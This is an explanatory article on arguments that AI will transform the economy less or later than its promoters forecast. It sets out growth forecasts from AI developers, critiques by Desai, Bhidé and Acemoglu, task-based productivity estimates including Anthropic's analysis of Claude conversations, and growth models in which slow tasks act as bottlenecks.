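# Arguments that AI will change the world less, or later, than promised

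## What has been promised and what the sceptics dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most of the public argument about AI has concerned large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out longer jobs on a computer. Many people who build and finance these systems predict that the systems will soon match the best human experts, and that economies will then grow several times faster than they do now. Many economists and other academics expect smaller or later effects. Some of them doubt that the technology will keep improving quickly. Others think firms will be slow to use it, or that total output will rise only modestly even if firms use it everywhere.

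### Promises with a number or a date

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has changed his forecast for economic growth several times. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* gives his forecast as "something like 10-15 percent per year". In Davos in January 2026 he lowered the range to 5 to 10% and thought it might come with 10% unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and Unemployment*. A few weeks later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we may get 10-20% per year growth in the economy" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He also worried that growth could reach 50% around Silicon Valley and stay near its present rate elsewhere.

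Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a higher figure in a June 2024 essay, writing that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond" (quoted in OODA Loop). He had worked on safety research at OpenAI and then founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence, or AGI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024). AGI has no agreed definition, but most people use the term for a system that matches human ability across a wide range of intellectual work. OODA Loop also quotes a tweet by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

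In the same essay, *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", a forecast he made by extending trend lines. The computing power used for training had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and the efficiency of the algorithms by about as much again, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold each year. He also counted "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. By his reckoning, gains of this kind had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student in four years, and he expected a jump of similar size by 2027.

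Amodei predicts a "country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel laureates that can do any work people do through a computer. He told Patel that he expected it in 2026, or maybe 2027, but called this a hunch and said he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. He was more confident that it would arrive within ten years, and put the chance of that at 90%.

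Critics do not always report these dates accurately. A critical essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) lists Elon Musk as saying in December 2025 that AGI could arrive in 2026, and gives Amodei's date as around 2029, two or three years later than the date he gave Patel. Nearly all the predictions are hedged with "could", "may" or "plausible", which makes them hard to refute. To show that one has failed, a sceptic needs the speaker's own words, the date and the stated uncertainty. As of early December 2026, the periods that Aschenbrenner and Amodei named had not yet ended.

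### Growth rates, levels and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. "Real" GDP removes the effect of changing prices, and economic growth normally means the yearly percentage change in real GDP. Haircuts and aircraft have no common unit, so statisticians combine the growth of each product, weighted by what people spend on it. This is why the Stanford economist Phil Trammell said, on a podcast from the research group Epoch AI, that "real GDP is not a quantity". Some of AI's real benefits will barely show up in the growth figures, because a wholly new product has no earlier price to compare with and a free one has hardly any weight.

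The promised growth rates are enormous by historical standards. Output per person grew about 2% a year over the twentieth century, according to *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on AI and growth in Asterisk. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, in The Gradient, points out that the trend rate per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3%, even with steam, electricity, modern medicine and the internet. Total GDP grows somewhat faster than output per person wherever the population is rising. Economists often call growth far above this range explosive, and a convenient threshold is 10% a year for the whole economy.

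People on both sides switch between growth rates and levels ("AI will double the economy"), and the two are easy to confuse. If an economy becomes M times as large in T years, its yearly growth rate g is

g = M^(1/T) − 1

Doubling in 15 years therefore takes 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7% a year. Growing tenfold in 15 years takes 16.6%.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (start = 1) |
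|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.6 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 5 | 8.1 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

Someone who expects AI to double the economy in 15 years is therefore predicting growth well above the long-run trend of the leading economy, but less than half the rate that counts as explosive. The formula also helps with vague claims. OODA Loop reads Douglas's "doublings" as growth of 100% a year, but that follows only if each doubling takes one year. Two doublings spread over the 2030s would need about 15% a year, which is inside Amodei's range. A one-off gain raises growth only temporarily. If AI makes an economy 10% larger than it would otherwise have been, and the gain arrives over ten years, growth is about one percentage point higher for those ten years and then returns to its previous rate.

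Two further measures separate the sources of growth. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because people work more cleverly or simply because each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is what remains after economists subtract the contributions of equipment and hours:

growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of hours)

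Suppose output grows by 4%, the stock of machines and buildings by 6% and hours by 1%, and that capital receives a third of national income. Labour productivity, or output per hour, has then risen by about 3%. Capital accounts for 2 points of the growth in output and hours for two thirds of a point, which leaves about 1.3 points for TFP. A country that buys many machines can raise labour productivity substantially while TFP barely moves, so a technology's apparent effect may depend on which measure is used.

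A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and enables complementary inventions. Chen takes this definition, in *AI is Going to Change Everything (Even if You Lose Money)*, from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995). Optimists and sceptics can both accept that AI fits it and still draw opposite conclusions. Sceptics expect a long wait for the complementary inventions. Optimists answer that AI can do some of the inventing, and that it could also do the work of the people who use the inventions. The largest growth figures depend on this second possibility. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and found none decisive. They concluded that if AI could replace human labour broadly, growth could plausibly speed up about tenfold, in part because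 an AI workforce, unlike a human one, can expand very quickly. Their conclusion doesn't include a date for such AI.

### Desai on magical thinking

Mihir Desai, who teaches finance at Harvard's business and law schools, objects to the practice of making such promises. His best-known statement of the case, *The Crypto Collapse and the End of the Magical Thinking*, appeared in the New York Times in January 2023 and is mostly about cryptocurrency. It defines magical thinking as the assumption that favourable conditions will last forever "without regard for history". People who think this way play down constraints and trade-offs, look only at good outcomes and novelty, and mistake commerce for virtue. Desai mainly blames a long period of very low interest rates, but also consumer technology, anger after the 2008 financial crisis and boredom during the pandemic. Low rates let investors forgive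 mediocre businesses and bid up assets whose payoff was distant and unlikely.

Desai mentioned AI in only one sentence, complaining that people tell him firms can solve every business problem by feeding enough data to an AI system and adding a little design thinking. He then said that new technologies and low interest rates had not changed the fundamentals of business, and that exaggerating the scope of technological change to a young generation would leave them disaffected. He did not forecast what AI would be able to do.

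Desai was blunter in a lecture called "The Era of Magical Thinking" at the Chautauqua Institution in New York State, probably in the summer of 2025, since he spoke of Musk's role in the Trump administration. According to The Chautauquan Daily's *Harvard Professor Desai's lecture contained criticism of financial markets*, he did not expect AI to save the economy, said that new technologies never had, and described AI as "a cycle of hype to generate returns". In his account, a founder makes "remarkably unverifiable promises way out into the future", raises money cheaply on them, and moves on to whatever investors want next. He gave the example of Musk, saying that Tesla was a car company, then a software company, and is now an AI company "because that's where the money is".

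Desai's thin record on AI consists of one sentence in an essay on another subject, plus a quoted phrase and some paraphrase in a local newspaper. He also discussed whether ChatGPT is transformational in a March 2023 podcast, but that alone does not show what he concluded. He gives no estimate, date or explanation of why the technology should stall in either the essay or the lecture.

Desai does give a reason to discount the testimony of interested parties, and it has some force here, since Amodei sells AI and Aschenbrenner founded a fund that invests in it. But a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and the comparison with cryptocurrency is weak in at least one respect. Desai complained that crypto had no economic function, whereas Anthropic had customers. By Amodei's figures, its revenue was about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to 10 billion in 2025. Desai could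 fairly reply that revenue is not profit. Amodei himself said that "each model makes money, but the company loses money", because each new model costs far more to train than the last. The dates of the forecasts fit Desai's pattern less well. He says this kind of promoter does better the further off the promise is, but outsiders can soon check a forecast for 2026 or 2027.

### Bhidé on gradual technology

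Amar Bhidé, a professor of health policy at Columbia University who has written at length on innovation, gave a fuller argument from a similar outlook in 2024. *The Boring Truth About AI* was a response to people who compare AI to nuclear weapons. Bhidé wrote that transformative technologies, from steam engines to mRNA vaccines, develop over a long time through the work of many people, who discover unexpected problems and solve them one at a time. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb very quickly, was an exception because it had a wartime mandate. AI looks to him like the normal case, since developers had already worked on it for seven decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after an IBM researcher wrote a chess-playing program. Its successor, Watson, won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 and then failed commercially.

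Bhidé also argued in the essay that machine learning, the statistical method behind language models, needs reliable feedback, which requires clear outcomes from a stable process. He thought the method's useful scope was limited because human intentions are ambiguous and people are impulsive and creative. He noted that airport software recognises his face without error, while sixteen generations of dictation software had failed to follow his slow and careful speech. When he tried ChatGPT in December 2022 for help with a book, its answers were often invented, and checking them took more time than they saved.

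The anecdotes concern the first public version of ChatGPT, from 2022, so they are weak evidence about its successors. The point about feedback has held up better, and Amodei partly agrees with it. He told Patel that he was nearly certain about tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming, and that his one remaining doubt on long timescales concerned tasks without such a check, like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. But he disagrees with Bhidé about transfer, saying that models trained on checkable tasks already show substantial improvement on the others. If he is right, the lack of feedback limits AI much less than Bhidé's argument suggests.

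### Three claims that need separate evidence

Bhidé's essay runs together two propositions, that AI itself improves slowly and that useful technologies take a long time to work their way into ordinary life. Scholars of the debate sometimes do the same. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the disputants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and define the sceptics as an eclectic group who share a disbelief that AI can or will live up to high expectations. "Can" and "will" are different doubts. It helps to distinguish three claims:

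- **Slow capability.** What AI systems can do when someone tests them will improve slowly, or will level off well short of human experts.
- **Slow diffusion.** People and organisations will take a long time to put those abilities to everyday use.
- **Small economic effect.** Output and productivity will rise only modestly even where AI is in use.

Test results are evidence of how capable AI systems are, adoption figures of how widely they have spread, and company and national accounts of how large their effect is. A very strong test result can refute the claim that capability is advancing slowly without refuting the claims that AI will spread slowly or have a small effect. Likewise, disappointing productivity figures do not show that the systems are weak.

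In the Asterisk debate, the economist Matt Clancy doubted only the size of AI's effect. Asked to suppose that AI automates the vast majority of tasks that people now do, he accepted the premise and spoke of a time "once we deploy AI throughout the economy", so he disputed neither capability nor diffusion. He thought it very likely that growth would then pick up, but he gave explosive growth only a 10 to 20% chance, while his opponent gave it 65%.

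Other sceptics emphasise different reasons. *AI as Normal Technology*, for instance, argues that AI will spread slowly, so its effects will take decades. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who has published a low estimate of AI's effect on productivity, bases his case partly on the limits of what AI can do. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of his view, the gains optimists expect would effectively require AGI, because AI does well on easy, well-defined tasks and the economy has too few of them.

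Even a company that builds AI can predict startling advances in capability but fairly restrained economic growth. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes three scenarios for the American economy that Anthropic published in September 2026. In the mildest, AI helps workers and matters about as much as the internet did. In the most extreme, it does almost all knowledge work and the economy grows by 15% a year. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, though employers do not yet use it for all of that work, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. If the normal rate is about 2%, the economy would grow by 4% a year, well below the 4.7% needed to double it in 15 years.

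Fisher and Severini think that the dispute is fundamentally philosophical, and more about how history and technological change work than about the machines. They have a point about whether AGI will ever transform society, since detailed knowledge of today's systems cannot settle that question. Their view is less convincing for claims with numbers and dates. For example, we will be able to check in the national accounts whether the American economy grew by 10% in some year before 2035.

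Slow capability and slow diffusion are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Amodei says both are moving exponentially, with diffusion behind capability. A large company that wants Anthropic's programming tool has to take it through legal, security and compliance reviews, and then explain it to managers two levels down, so it starts using the tool months after a start-up does. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after the "country of geniuses", or possibly five, and he bought computing power accordingly. If the geniuses come "in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027", he said in a passage that Ma (2026) also reported, "you go bankrupt."

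Patel rejected this explanation, telling Amodei that diffusion is "cope", an excuse people use when a model cannot do the job. He argued that an AI worker should be easier to take on than a human being, because it can read a company's entire files in minutes and an employer can copy one that has already proved itself. Yet firms still pay people some $50 trillion a year in wages. In his own business, he needed someone to pick the best clips from transcripts, a text-only task that should suit a language model perfectly. He rated the models at perhaps seven out of ten on it and still hired people, because he could correct a person over several months and watch the work improve. An adoption survey would record Patel as a slow adopter, though by his own account he was waiting for a capability that the models did not yet have.

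## Estimates built from savings on single tasks

To turn savings on a single task, such as picking clips from transcripts in a small business, into a figure for a whole economy, an economist has to know how much of the economy's work AI can help with and how much cheaper it makes that work. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made this calculation for the United States in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He was responding to forecasts such as one from Goldman Sachs, which expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual American productivity growth for a decade. Acemoglu concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which is about as much as output per person grows in four months at its usual rate of 2% a year.

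### From one task to the whole economy

Acemoglu uses a task-based model, which treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or by capital (machines and software). In this model, AI can raise productivity by taking over tasks from people, helping people with tasks they keep, improving the machines that already do a task, or creating new tasks. Acemoglu's estimate covers only the first two.

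To add up the savings he uses Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small improvements in a competitive economy,

growth of TFP = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of GDP × the cost saving on that task)

Suppose a task makes up 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources, or 0.2% more output with the same resources. Some workers will also move to other tasks and some prices will change. Economists can ignore these knock-on effects if the improvement is small, because in a competitive economy an extra hour of work is already worth about the same in every task, so moving it gains almost nothing. With one average saving for all the tasks that AI affects, the formula becomes

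TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving

Acemoglu took both inputs from other people's research. For the share, he began with a study by Eloundou and colleagues. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, rate 19,265 task descriptions from an American database of occupations. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed if AI, together with software that developers might build on it, could affect more than half of the activities in the task. He weighted each occupation by its total wages and found exposed tasks made up 20% of the total.

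A task is exposed if AI could do it, but using AI may cost more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks in computer vision (software that interprets images) within ten years. Acemoglu applied the 23% to every exposed task, including writing and programming. He admitted that this was "not an innocuous step", but he had no equivalent figure for other kinds of AI. The affected share is therefore 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of GDP.

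For the saving, he averaged two experiments on workers, one on writing tasks (a 40% gain in speed) and one on customer service (14%), which gives 27%. That is a saving on labour, and labour makes up only 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so the saving on total cost is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%. Then

TFP gain = 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

This adds a little under 0.07 of a percentage point to growth each year. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms buy extra equipment when it becomes more productive. Acemoglu estimated that GDP would rise by 1.16% if investment rises in proportion, and by up to 1.56% with a large investment boom. He added that the extra equipment does not by itself make people better off, since they have to consume less to pay for it.

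All these inputs describe AI as people knew it in 2023 and early 2024. The writers in the experiment, for example, used ChatGPT-3.5.

### The discount for hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu thought that even 0.66% was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that suit AI unusually well. He calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple link between actions and outcomes. Boiling an egg is easy, and so is writing a standard piece of code, which either runs or does not. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because the answer depends on the patient's history and on many rare conditions, and there is no large collection of correct diagnoses to learn from. On hard tasks AI has to learn mostly by imitating people, so Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as the average person, which leaves less to gain. His argument is close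 to Bhidé's about feedback, but he also estimates the size of the effect.

To get the number, his research assistant sorted 500 exposed tasks by hand into easy and hard, and a statistical model trained on those sorted all 4,089. About 73% came out as easy, weighted by wages. Nobody had measured the savings on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed 7% of labour costs, half the figure from the customer-service experiment. After the adjustment for labour's share of costs, that becomes 3.7%:

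TFP gain = 0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053, or 0.53%

The 7% is a guess, but it hardly affects the result and matters far less than the other inputs. The total would be 0.48% if AI saved nothing on hard tasks, and 0.66% again if it saved as much on them as on easy ones.

### Which inputs matter most

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's result. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the Stone Center at MIT, Acemoglu's university, lists the inputs side by side. The last column below shows how Acemoglu's 0.66% changes when his inputs are replaced, one at a time, with Aghion and Bunel's.

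| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four together | | | 6.8% |

Each estimate multiplies its inputs, so several moderate disagreements produce a tenfold gap. The two inputs that determine how much of the economy AI affects account for a factor of 6.5, and the other two for a factor of about 1.6. Acemoglu thought that only a larger share of affected tasks would change his answer much. Given the savings that researchers had measured by then, he was right, but a saving of 80% would also triple his result.

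Acemoglu's low figure depends at least as much on how few tasks AI can handle, and how little it saves on each, as on slow diffusion. If firms found AI profitable in every exposed task, the 23% in his formula would become 100%, and the result would be 0.20 × 0.144, or 2.9% over ten years, which is still less than 0.3 of a point a year.

Other economists have kept the framework but changed how it treats adoption. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines the framework with a timeline based on how the commercial web and cloud computing spread, and counts a wider range of occupations as affected. At the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) worked sector by sector, accounting for each industry's exposure to AI, its likely adoption and what it buys from other industries. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 of a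 percentage point a year to TFP growth, roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's figure. They assumed that AI would reach many more tasks than his 4.6%, but their model also includes the Baumol effect, the rising share of spending that goes to activities whose productivity grows slowly, which lowers the total.

The same arithmetic can also produce very large numbers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the full version of Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks, firms use it in 20% of the cases where they could, and it cuts costs there by about a quarter. With these inputs, which are nearly the same as Acemoglu's, TFP rises by 0.7% over six years. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 50% of tasks, firms use it in 60% of the cases where they could, costs there fall by more than half, and TFP rises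 by 13.4%. (The 15% growth in that scenario is the annual GDP growth rate reached by 2030, not an average for TFP.) Korinek, Jones and colleagues offer the scenarios as illustrations and do not say which is most likely.

### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

Acemoglu had to take his savings figure from two experiments. Anthropic has records of how people use its chatbot, Claude, and in November 2025 it published an estimate based on them. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken a professional without AI, and how long they had taken the person with it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%. In one extreme case, teachers took 11 minutes to finish curriculum work that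 Claude estimated would otherwise have taken them four and a half hours.

They then matched the conversations to the same database of occupations that Eloundou and colleagues had used. Claude estimated how people in each occupation divide their working time among tasks, and Tamkin and McCrory weighted the occupations by total wages. They assumed no gain on tasks that were missing from the sample. If it takes ten years for everyone to adopt AI, and the models do not improve in the meantime, labour productivity grows by an extra 1.8% a year and TFP by an extra 1.1%. The gain in TFP over a decade is roughly sixteen times Acemoglu's estimate.

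The difference in the gain per task accounts for the largest part of the gap between the two estimates, though *AI Economics* (2026), which compares them, attributes the whole gap to it. Tamkin and McCrory measure the gain as a logarithm. Someone who needs 18 minutes instead of 90 can do five times as much in an hour, and the natural logarithm of five is 1.6, about six times Acemoglu's 0.27. Their extra 1.8% a year comes to 18% over ten years, and dividing that by 1.6 implies that AI speeds up about 11% of all paid work. Acemoglu's figure was only 4.6% because he assumed that most exposed tasks would not be worth automating, whereas Tamkin and McCrory assumed that everybody adopts the technology.

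### Time saved in a chat and time saved in a job

The 80% saving covers only the time up to the end of the conversation. If the user then spends half an hour checking and rewriting the answer, a 90-minute task takes 48 minutes instead of 18, and the saving drops from 80% to 47%. The gain in logarithms falls from 1.6 to 0.63. If that were typical, labour productivity would grow by about an extra 0.7% a year instead of 1.8%.

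Nobody knows how much checking is typical. Tamkin and McCrory say that they cannot see this work and that their figures probably overstate current gains to some degree. They also note that controlled trials have usually found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that in some cases AI made people slower. Some of those trials tested older models, so they don't show how large the saving is now.

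Tamkin and McCrory tested how well Claude estimates how long tasks take. They gave it the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software jobs whose real duration was on record. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers, who knew the code. This is respectable given how little information Claude had, although it tended to overestimate short jobs and underestimate long ones. The test covered only how long software work takes without AI, not how much time AI saves.

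The estimate is also subject to selection bias. People bring Claude the work they expect it to do well, and the calculation applies the saving on that work to every instance of the same task. A lawyer who uses Claude for routine contracts may be right not to use it for difficult ones. The rest of each job also stays much the same. Software developers contribute 19% of the total gain in the estimate, but Tamkin and McCrory found no meaningful use of AI for supervising other engineers or coordinating the installation of systems. Saving an hour on code adds little if the developer spends that hour waiting for a colleague.

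Anthropic's original estimate did not account for tasks at which Claude fails, an omission the company corrected within two months. With success rates included, the extra growth in labour productivity falls to 1.2 percentage points a year for tasks like those on the Claude website, and to 1.0 for tasks like those that businesses send through its programming interface, according to *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of the company's January report. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* gives the underlying rates. Through the programming interface, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. On the website, the success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. Anthropic attributed this to users being able to correct Claude as they go, though correcting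 it also takes time.

Even the lower of the corrected figures is far above Acemoglu's. His inputs, converted to labour productivity, give a gain of 1.2% over ten years (0.046 × 0.27), or about 0.12 of a percentage point a year. For Anthropic's method to give a result that low, the unseen work and the unsuitable cases would have to remove nearly nine tenths of the remaining gain. It seems unlikely to me that checking time alone would remove that much, but it would be possible if most firms also found, as Acemoglu assumed, that three quarters of the suitable tasks were not worth handing over.

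 Acemoglu's 23% would bring 1.0 down to 0.23, and checking that halved the gain would bring it to about 0.12.

### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, and large ones cause errors in both directions. Acemoglu's version understates large savings because it counts an 80% saving as 0.8, although output per hour rises fivefold. But tasks in his model are poor substitutes for one another, so when one becomes very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it. Further savings on that task then matter less than its original share suggests, and the theorem overstates them.

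His version also has a ceiling. If AI affected every task in the economy and made all labour free, the formula would give 1 × 0.535, a 54% rise in TFP over ten years, or about 4.4% a year. No inputs produce TFP growth of 10% a year, so the low estimate is not evidence against explosive growth. Acemoglu does not claim that it is. He writes that he cannot completely rule out a revolution in every part of the economy, that there was no sign of one so far, and that his paper does not address it.

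The larger omissions are new tasks and faster research. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could add more to productivity than all the savings on existing ones, and that new tasks and products mattered a great deal for electricity and the internet. He leaves them out for three reasons. They are hard to measure. He expects few useful new tasks soon, because the technology industry is putting its effort into automation and making money from personal data. And better results may need new institutions and regulation. He argued again for directing AI towards new tasks in *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), an episode of the podcast Me, Myself, and AI.

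Some new tasks may also do harm while adding to GDP. Acemoglu cites an experiment in which students valued their use of social media at about $53 a month on average, but would have paid $19 a month for everyone they knew to stop using it. Applying that ratio to online advertising and computer security, he suggests AI could appear to raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by 0.72%. He calls this estimate very speculative, and it assumes all the revenue behind the 2% comes from harmful activity.

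He says much less about science. He mentions AI's successes in predicting protein shapes and finding new crystals but says, without offering a calculation, that large-scale advances of this sort do not seem likely to matter within ten years.

Critics have focused on these choices. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the four ways AI could raise productivity and examines why Acemoglu's conclusions differ so much from those of many other economists. Tamkin and McCrory leave out the same things but treat the omissions as limits of their method. They point out that the big gains from electricity and computing came when firms reorganised production, and that innovation drives long-run growth. They also think their figure could be roughly a lower bound, because they expect the models to keep improving. Korinek and colleagues include innovation directly in their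 model.

The critics are right about the label "upper bound". Acemoglu's 0.66% may be an upper bound on savings in existing tasks, given what researchers had measured by 2024, but it cannot be one on AI's total effect, because he leaves out two channels that he says could be large. His reason about the industry's priorities is a judgement about companies, which can change course. But the critics have not measured the missing channels either, and we cannot infer from a large effect in principle how much will arrive by 2034.

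### What Acemoglu said in 2026

Acemoglu was still giving almost the same numbers two years later. In April 2026 he said that widespread automation would not come in the next few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In June he estimated that over a decade AI would raise TFP by roughly 0.55% and GDP by 1 to 1.5%, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

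In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu in July whether he wished to revise the estimate, given how fast the models were improving and Anthropic's revenue was growing. Acemoglu said yes, "a little bit, but not radically". He said the models had advanced faster than he expected when he wrote the paper, but the applications that ordinary firms need had developed "pretty sluggishly". He thought that AI agents, which carry out long jobs on their own, might speed this up. He said it would be a game-changer if small and medium-sized firms could buy many ready-made applications within two or three years, but he expected progress to remain somewhat slow.

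Cowen suggested that AI would add at least half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as computers did in the late 1990s. Acemoglu replied that this would be amazing and he wished it were so, but that the 1990s boom followed some twenty years of investment, and productivity growth from the 1970s to 2008 as a whole was not especially rapid. He expects the decade to 2034 to look similar, with one or two very good years. Half a point a year would add about 5% over ten years, more than seven times Acemoglu's original estimate. National figures do not yet support Cowen's view. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far.

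Acemoglu's reasons have changed more than his estimate. In 2024 the estimate was low mainly because AI could do few tasks and saved little on each, but in July 2026 he put more weight on slow diffusion. If the models are better than he expected, the 20% and 27% figures should also rise, but he did not say by how much. In a series of posts in October, he wrote that current models have "impressive capabilities" and that AI is "potentially very important and transformative". He made the second remark while arguing that voters should have a say in how AI develops, and he gave no new estimate with it. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects these posts with Gans's replies.

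## Growth models in which slow tasks hold back fast ones

Acemoglu's estimate is low partly because he expected AI to do few tasks. Other economists accept that AI may do most tasks extremely well, but still expect growth to stay in single digits for a decade or more. They argue that an economy needs many different things at once. If software and legal advice become nearly free while houses take as long to build and patients need as much nursing as before, total output rises much less than you would expect from the progress in software. The slow tasks are bottlenecks, which some of these economists call "weak links".

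### How slow tasks limit output

How much the slow tasks matter depends on how easily people can replace them with fast ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the relative amounts of two things that people use when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is one half and one thing halves in price, people use about 41% more of it relative to the other but spend about 29% less on it relative to the other. If the elasticity is above one, they spend relatively more on the thing that got cheaper.

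Now divide all tasks into a group that AI automates and a group that it leaves alone. Let s be the automated group's share of spending before automation, and let A be the number of times more productive that group becomes. If the elasticity is one half and output starts at 1,

output = 1 / (s/A + (1 − s))

The same arithmetic applies to a commute. If someone spends half an hour on a train and half an hour walking, a faster train can cut the journey by at most half.

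| Share automated (s) | Output if A = 2 | A = 10 | A = 100 | A unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

With unlimited productivity in 2% of the economy, roughly the share of software in American GDP, output rises by about 2%. With half the economy automated it doubles, and with 90% automated it rises tenfold. The last case favours the optimists, because a tenfold rise over 15 years means growth of 16.6% a year. The same formula therefore supports either side, depending on how much of the economy AI can reach. (For small improvements it gives the same answer as Hulten's theorem.)

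The same logic explains the Baumol effect, noted by the economist William Baumol in the 1960s, in which spending shifts towards activities that improve slowly. A school has to pay teachers enough to keep them from leaving for other jobs, so their wages rise with productivity elsewhere even if each teacher still teaches thirty children. In the formula, if AI makes half the economy ten times as productive, that half's share of spending falls from 50% to 9%, and further progress there adds little to total output. The Gradient cites work by Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok on how this has already happened, as televisions and food became cheap while health care and education, which they cannot replace, took up more of people's income.

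Computers show a similar pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that payments to the owners of information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of American business income in the late 1990s and have since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. An elasticity of substitution below one would produce that fall. Estimates of the elasticity between machines and workers are typically between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, and use 0.3.

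The choice matters a great deal. For an elasticity σ and unlimited productivity, the general formula is

output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Automating 90% of the economy multiplies output by 10 if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, but by only 2.7 if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. Automating that work raises output by just under 20% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5, and by about 240% if it is 0.75.

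These calculations leave out that workers displaced by AI can move to other work. Suppose people do all the work in an economy, AI takes over half of it at no cost, and everyone displaced moves to the slow tasks and does them as well as the people already there. If σ is 0.5, output then quadruples instead of doubling. Few programmers could become competent nurses or electricians within a year or two, so the static formula is probably a better guide to the first few years than to the following decades.

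### What past automation shows

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford's business school, studied how much bottlenecks had slowed past growth. They used official data on output, capital and hours in American private business from 1950 to 2023, with separate figures for farming, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. Like Acemoglu, they used a task-based model. In theirs, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

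No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. People still received 58% of the income in 2023 for doing the remaining fifth, as one would expect from the Baumol effect.

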